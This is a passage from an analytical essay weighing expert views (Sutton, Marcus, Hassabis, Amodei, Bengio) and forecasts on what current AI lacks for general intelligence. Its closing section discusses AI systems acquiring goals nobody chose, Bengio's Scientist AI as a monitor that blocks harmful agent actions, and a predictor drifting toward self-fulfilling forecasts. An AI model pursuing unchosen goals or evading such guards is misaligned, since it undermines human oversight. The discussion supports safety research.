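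The systems built on his ideas support part of the case. The robot that used V-JEPA 2 succeeded much more often once researchers added a second level of planning. This is good evidence that planning on several levels helps with distant goals, but much weaker evidence that language models can't do it, because agents built on language models complete computer tasks far longer than any these robots have attempted.

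### Does a language model have a goal?

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, thinks a different principle is missing. He accepts the definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he denies that language models have goals. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel suggested that predicting the next word is a goal. Sutton answered that it can't be, because predicting words doesn't change the world. He argued that without a goal, nothing makes one reply better than another, so the system can't find out that it was wrong. He also denied that the models have a world model, saying they can predict "what a person would say" but not what will happen.

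Patel's strongest reply was that models had just won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton conceded that a mathematical system can have the goal of finding a proof and that "they are in some way given that goal". He thought mathematics was a special case because a machine can calculate the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by trying them.

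Sutton has since widened the concession. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his argument from June 2026 that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. A plain generative model only produces variations. But he counted AlphaProof, which finds formal proofs, and the programming agent Claude Code among the systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery", because a proof checker or a test suite evaluates what they produce. Claude Code runs on a language model, so the objection now applies only to language models without a check on their output.

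Sutton uses "goal" to mean a reward that measures how well a system is doing. His algorithms and the language-model agents trained on outcomes both have such a reward, and a person usually chooses it. His criticism is therefore about whether a system has a goal, and it leaves open whether a machine could choose its own.

Sutton's remaining disagreement is about when learning happens. After training a model, a company freezes its connection strengths, and Sutton says that such a system can't be surprised in any useful sense. Patel pointed out that a model often notices a mistake in the middle of a problem and changes its approach. That is a real adjustment, but it disappears with the context unless the software running the model saves a note of it.

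In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him as saying that deep learning needs "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders describe their big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every approximation of it goes out of date. An agent therefore has to keep correcting its own approximation. According to the page's summary, Sutton puts language models at about a quarter of intelligence.

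The same month, Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that learning from human data had reached its limit, according to 金 (2026), in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*. He said that companies had used up many of the best sources and that this kind of learning can't create new knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that start from human knowledge, as has happened before in AI. Much of the progress since 2025 did come from reinforcement learning, which supports his emphasis on experience. But the systems that made this progress began as language models, which Sutton had called "starting in the wrong place".

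### Marcus and the hybrid systems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made the broadest version of the complaint. In 2018 he listed ten limits of deep learning, including that it couldn't distinguish causes from correlations and had no natural way to handle hierarchical structure. He recommends combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The *Transformer* article "Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough" (July 2026) lists this neurosymbolic approach among the main alternatives to larger models.

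In 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". As a forecast of what such systems would be able to do, this failed badly, since they can now do long programming tasks and olympiad mathematics, which they could not do then. His remedy, combining networks with explicit rules, has done better. Most agents now do this, with a language model writing a program, an ordinary computer running it, and the model reading the result. In September 2026 Marcus still disputed that GPT-6 Astra amounted to general intelligence.

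Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and describes the opposing view as a hunch that such a crude strategy couldn't be enough. That description is fair to the general claim that scaling won't be enough, but less fair to Pearl's claim, which rests on a proof about one kind of data.

### Hassabis's list of missing pieces

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded what is now Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. He has long said that present systems lack some abilities, but he expects researchers to supply them soon. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory as missing, and added that a system should be able to invent hypotheses as well as prove them. As an example, he asked whether a system that could play Go at the level of a world champion could also have invented the game.

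The list had hardly shortened by April 2026, when he named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In June, 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) reported that he considers a long context no substitute for memory, because an agent must also consolidate what it learns and not forget it. He thinks the next stage is AI that asks questions.

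His forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, has changed over time.

| When he gave the forecast | Forecast | Years it implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| May 2026 | around 2030, possibly sooner | about 2030 |
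| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

In Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, the source of the October figure, he says "I'm updating nearer and nearer." His forecasts did move nearer in 2026, but the newest one begins in the same year as the one from January 2025. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the middle rows may partly reflect different interviewers and wordings.

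The best evidence that these problems don't need new ideas is that some gaps have closed after small, known additions. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, a simple kind of memory. It is less clear whether hierarchical planning can be solved this way, because nobody has a general method for discovering good subgoals.

According to the Free Press Journal, Hassabis has also proposed testing originality by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would be hard to do because far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model needs. It would also test the ability to solve a problem more than the ability to choose one. The training data would include Einstein's 1911 paper on how gravity bends light, which states part of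 the problem, and if the examiners told the system to look for a new theory of gravity, they would have chosen its goal.

### Machines that do the research

The third position doesn't require anyone to know what is missing, because if present methods can automate AI research, the automated researchers can look for the missing idea. Even if Sutton or LeCun is right that a new principle is necessary, a language model could still find it, which makes this position harder to oppose than it first appears.

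Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of the view that more of the present methods will be enough. The Free Press Journal reports that in January 2025 he forecast AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, that is, between January 2027 and January 2028. In March 2025 he also expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic put the share of its merged code written by its models at over 80% in May 2026, eight months after that period ended, and one AI company's code is a much easier case than everybody's. He was wrong about the date, but much closer than a sceptic would have expected. In a September 2026 essay that called for a slower pace, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry".

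In October 2025, OpenAI also set target dates for an automated research intern (September 2026) and an automated AI researcher (March 2028). It announced that it had met the first target on schedule, by its own definition and measurements, though its agents still failed at most tasks that take a person four to eight hours. The second target requires much more, because a researcher must also decide what is worth trying, which an intern can leave to people.

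How quickly automated research would speed up depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Suppose AI does all the research, so that a system twice as good does twice as much research in a month. Let r be the number of times the system's quality doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. If the first doubling of quality takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
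|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

In this simple model, progress accelerates without limit in the first row, and in the last it fades even though machines do everything. Nobody knows the value of r well. The model also ignores experiments, which need computers however clever the researcher is.

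Partial automation would speed up research much less than full automation. Anthropic said that its model led 26% of its AI research work in August 2026. If machines did 26% of the work in no time and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Sceptics can point to this small speed-up, and advocates can point to the growth in the model's share of the work, which by the company's own ratings was under 1% in February.

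### What the forecasters mean

The forecasts differ by decades, partly because they describe different events. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a panel of experts and people with a strong record in forecasting ("superforecasters"). It used a demanding definition of AGI: a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

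The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives at all. They put the chance of that at 80%, which makes the chance of AGI by 2050 about 40%, so they think AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050. The 40% is approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. The institute has also reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress, so the panel's dates may move earlier.

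| Who | What is to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 to early 2028 |
| OpenAI | an automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | the full cognitive range of the brain | 2028 to 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | top-tenth performance in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

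One occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the event in the last row, while "almost all tasks" allows for exceptions. The people in the first three rows also run or speak for companies that benefit when others believe AGI is near, though they see unreleased systems that the panel doesn't.

Other forecasters start from time horizons. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, estimated the doubling time of these horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. In September the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers, which tentatively extrapolated that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Meta's AI chief made the boldest claim, saying in late November that superintelligence would surpass people in a little over a year, according to CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi*, a Vietnamese report that contrasts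 the claim with LeCun's calculation.

### Can text replace experiments?

All sides now agree that text contains the results of many interventions, but they disagree about the interventions that nobody has made or written down. LeCun thinks these make up most of what a child knows about objects. Advocates of present methods reply that a model can fill the gaps by experimenting, which is plainly true for software. An agent that changes one line of a program and runs the tests again has made an intervention and seen its effect. If each trial takes ten seconds, it can run more than 8,000 a day.

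A drug trial takes years, and the robot that used V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to plan each movement. If experiments are the bottleneck, present methods should do best where trials are quick and cheap, regardless of what the text contains, and lag in medicine and housework. This is roughly the pattern so far. LeCun's world models are meant to get around the bottleneck by letting a system experiment in imagination. IT之家 compares his view with a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who wants systems to build physical intuition in simulations before they write equations or code. But an imagined experiment repeats the errors of the model that produces it, and a model that learned from watching may mistake which of two variables causes the other.

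### Do test tasks resemble real projects?

Ramez Naam estimated the length of real work that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time, and his estimate was 33 times shorter than the figure on METR's scale. If the gap stays at 33 times, forecasts based on METR's tests are less than two years too early, because 33 times is about five doublings, which take about 20 months at four months each.

The sceptics' case is stronger if the gap doesn't stay constant. A year-long project differs from a day-long task in more than length, because people change its aim halfway, colleagues leave, and the customer turns out to want something else. Transformer reports that advocates of world models attribute language models' unreliability on such jobs to a weak model of cause and effect. A system has to break a goal such as "launch in a new market" into steps and substeps, and every choice depends on a guess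 about its consequences. METR's own observation that recent models were weak on tasks that call for judgment fits this account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies have trained the models less on such tasks.

### Goals without a score

The hardest disagreement comes from Sutton's demand for evaluation. Learning systems succeeded in 2025 and 2026 mostly on tasks where a program could check the result. The Decoder's account of Sutton's June argument leaves open how far such systems can go beyond programming, games and other clearly testable tasks.

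Those who expect the progress to carry over have two replies. The first is that a model can learn judgment from examples of good and bad judgment. An experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues gives reason for caution, because quick ratings favoured the machine's research ideas, but those ideas did not come out ahead once the projects were finished. The second reply is to wait for real outcomes and train on those. This would give accurate feedback, and a company could run thousands of projects in parallel. But if each project takes six months, the system gets only two rounds of learning a year, and buying more computers would not change that. Neither reply helps when people disagree about the goal, since no outcome would count as success for everyone.

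AI research complicates the argument for both sides. Much of it can be scored, for example by how well a new model predicts held-out text, so machines might automate a large part of it without acquiring general judgment. OpenAI's second target will test whether that part includes having the next important idea.

### Whether to build machines that choose goals

Yoshua Bengio thinks the most ambitious version of the long-term goals problem shouldn't be solved. He expects training to produce goals that nobody chose, so in 2025 he and his colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. That June he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

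The design combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the observed data, with a second part that answers questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their probability. If theories with a total probability of 70% imply that a drug is safe and the rest imply that it isn't, the system gives a 70% probability that the drug is safe. It treats a sentence in the training data as evidence that somebody wrote it and has to explain why they did, whereas a language model learns to write similar sentences. The system has no lasting goals and carries no plan from one question to the next.

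Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI to help scientists and to restrain other machines. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. The estimate has to be causal: if an agent wants to delete a backup, the Scientist AI has to predict what deleting it would cause. Records of past deletions could make the action look harmless, because careful people made most of them at safe moments.

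Critics have pointed out for years that a good enough predictor can easily be turned into an agent. A program can query it for the action most likely to reach some goal, carry out that action, and repeat. Bengio's group accepts that people could misuse its proposed system in this way. The proposal still removes one danger, because the goal comes from whoever wrote the program and not from the predictor, but it needs rules about who may write such programs.

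Companies also have reasons to prefer agents. An agent that fixes a program is worth more to a customer than a system that estimates whether a proposed fix will work. OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher also runs counter to Bengio's proposal. The proposal is most likely to be used as a guard on agents, because there it adds to a product that companies already want to sell.

Sutton's view implies a deeper objection, that a system can't learn what actions do by only watching. The Scientist AI proposal leaves the acting to people. Given the weather records without the pressure column, a Scientist AI could calculate that its two theories predict different numbers of storms if someone holds the barometer's needle down. A person could then run the experiment. Choosing the most informative experiment is a kind of goal, but it involves no preference about whether storms happen. It only partly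 replaces the curiosity that Hassabis hopes for, because the system can only rank experiments that test theories it already has.

Answers can affect the world too. If many people trust a forecast that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, so a system that learns only to be accurate could come to favour self-fulfilling forecasts. One way to avoid this is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. That question is about an intervention, or about a counterfactual if the forecast is already public. A machine designed to have no goals would therefore depend for its safety on the causal reasoning that Pearl says present systems can't do for themselves.
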